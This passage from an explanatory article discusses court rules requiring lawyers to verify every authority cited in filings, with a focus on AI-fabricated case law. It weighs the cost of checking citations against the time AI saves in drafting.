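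Deming's rule also favours a full check here. If looking up an authority costs $20 and an invented one costs $5,000, the threshold is again 0.4%. The National Law Review reports that the cost has exceeded $100,000 in a single matter. At $100,000, the threshold would be 0.02%.

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, has adopted a rule that requires filers to verify every authority they cite. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), a law firm's account, calls it the first such rule from a federal appeals court. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing certifies that a human has independently verified that the cited authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that each authority supports the point it is cited for. If the filer breaks the rule, the court may treat the affected argument as waived, strike the filing, or decide the appeal against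 the filer's side.

The proposal covered only filings prepared with generative AI. Baker Botts compared it with the adopted rule and quotes a final sentence that gives the certification the same force whether or not AI helped, though Henderson describes the adopted rule as limited to AI-assisted filings. The wider scope avoids arguments about what counts as using AI. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the tools involved in such incidents include Grammarly, which many people use only for proofreading.

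Checking that each case exists would take much less work than reading it, but would miss some errors. Of the 284 Canadian decisions that Droit-inc counted by early November, 54 involved misuse of AI other than citing nonexistent cases. Texas has provisionally approved a narrower rule, under which the signer vouches that citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated, but not that an authority supports the argument.

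Another court's error shows what an existence check can miss. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit decided it didn't need a special rule for AI and published a notice reminding lawyers of their existing duties. The notice cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), which exists but concerns forms in bankruptcy appeals. The court apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on the discipline of lawyers. The wrong number stayed on its website for more than two years, and a law firm and another judge repeated it. Nothing suggests AI caused the mistake, and anyone who opened the cited rule would have seen that it was the wrong one.

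### Does full checking cancel the time AI saves?

An article in The Texas Lawbook about the Fifth Circuit's earlier proposal objected that it may eventually become unreasonable to expect lawyers to verify everything AI produces, and that the tools are useless if lawyers can't rely on them to some extent. Arithmetic supports part of this objection. If AI saves six hours of drafting on a brief with 40 authorities, spending nine minutes checking each authority uses up all the time saved. Looking up a case takes less than nine minutes, but reading enough to see whether it supports the argument can take much longer.

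One reply is that a careful lawyer would have read those authorities anyway. The Tenth Circuit's rule requires the same verification for a brief written without AI. The fair comparison is then between AI and human drafting, both with checks, and AI can still save time on the writing. This reply is weaker for work in which people didn't previously check every claim, such as an internal memo. If errors in the memo would do little harm, then under Deming's rule it may be best not to check it at all.

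Skipping the check may also just pass the work to someone else. According to Droit-inc, the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court observed in August that filings by people without lawyers had become better written but contained more fictitious references, which the courts now have to verify one by one. The opposing side has to check them too. A rule that makes the filer check can therefore reduce the total checking, even if the filer no longer saves any work. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* supports the duty but concedes that its effect is unproven.

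Some lawyers object that checking every citation is not enough. In an emailed comment on the Fifth Circuit's proposal, published by Courthouse News (2024), Gary Sasso of the law firm Carlton Fields complained that a lawyer could have ChatGPT write a whole brief and then ask a first-year associate to confirm that the authorities exist and are described accurately. Even a perfect check of that kind can't reveal a stronger argument or an unfavourable precedent that the brief leaves out, so someone who knows the subject still has to look for what is missing.

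AI checkers can reduce the time people spend checking, but Hobbs and Hinson warn that flagging true statements wastes an expert's time and teaches people to ignore the checker. Asking the model for less text is a simpler way to save time. For example, a lawyer can ask for the 15 strongest authorities instead of 40. GPT-4o's longer biographies had a higher error rate as well as more facts to check.
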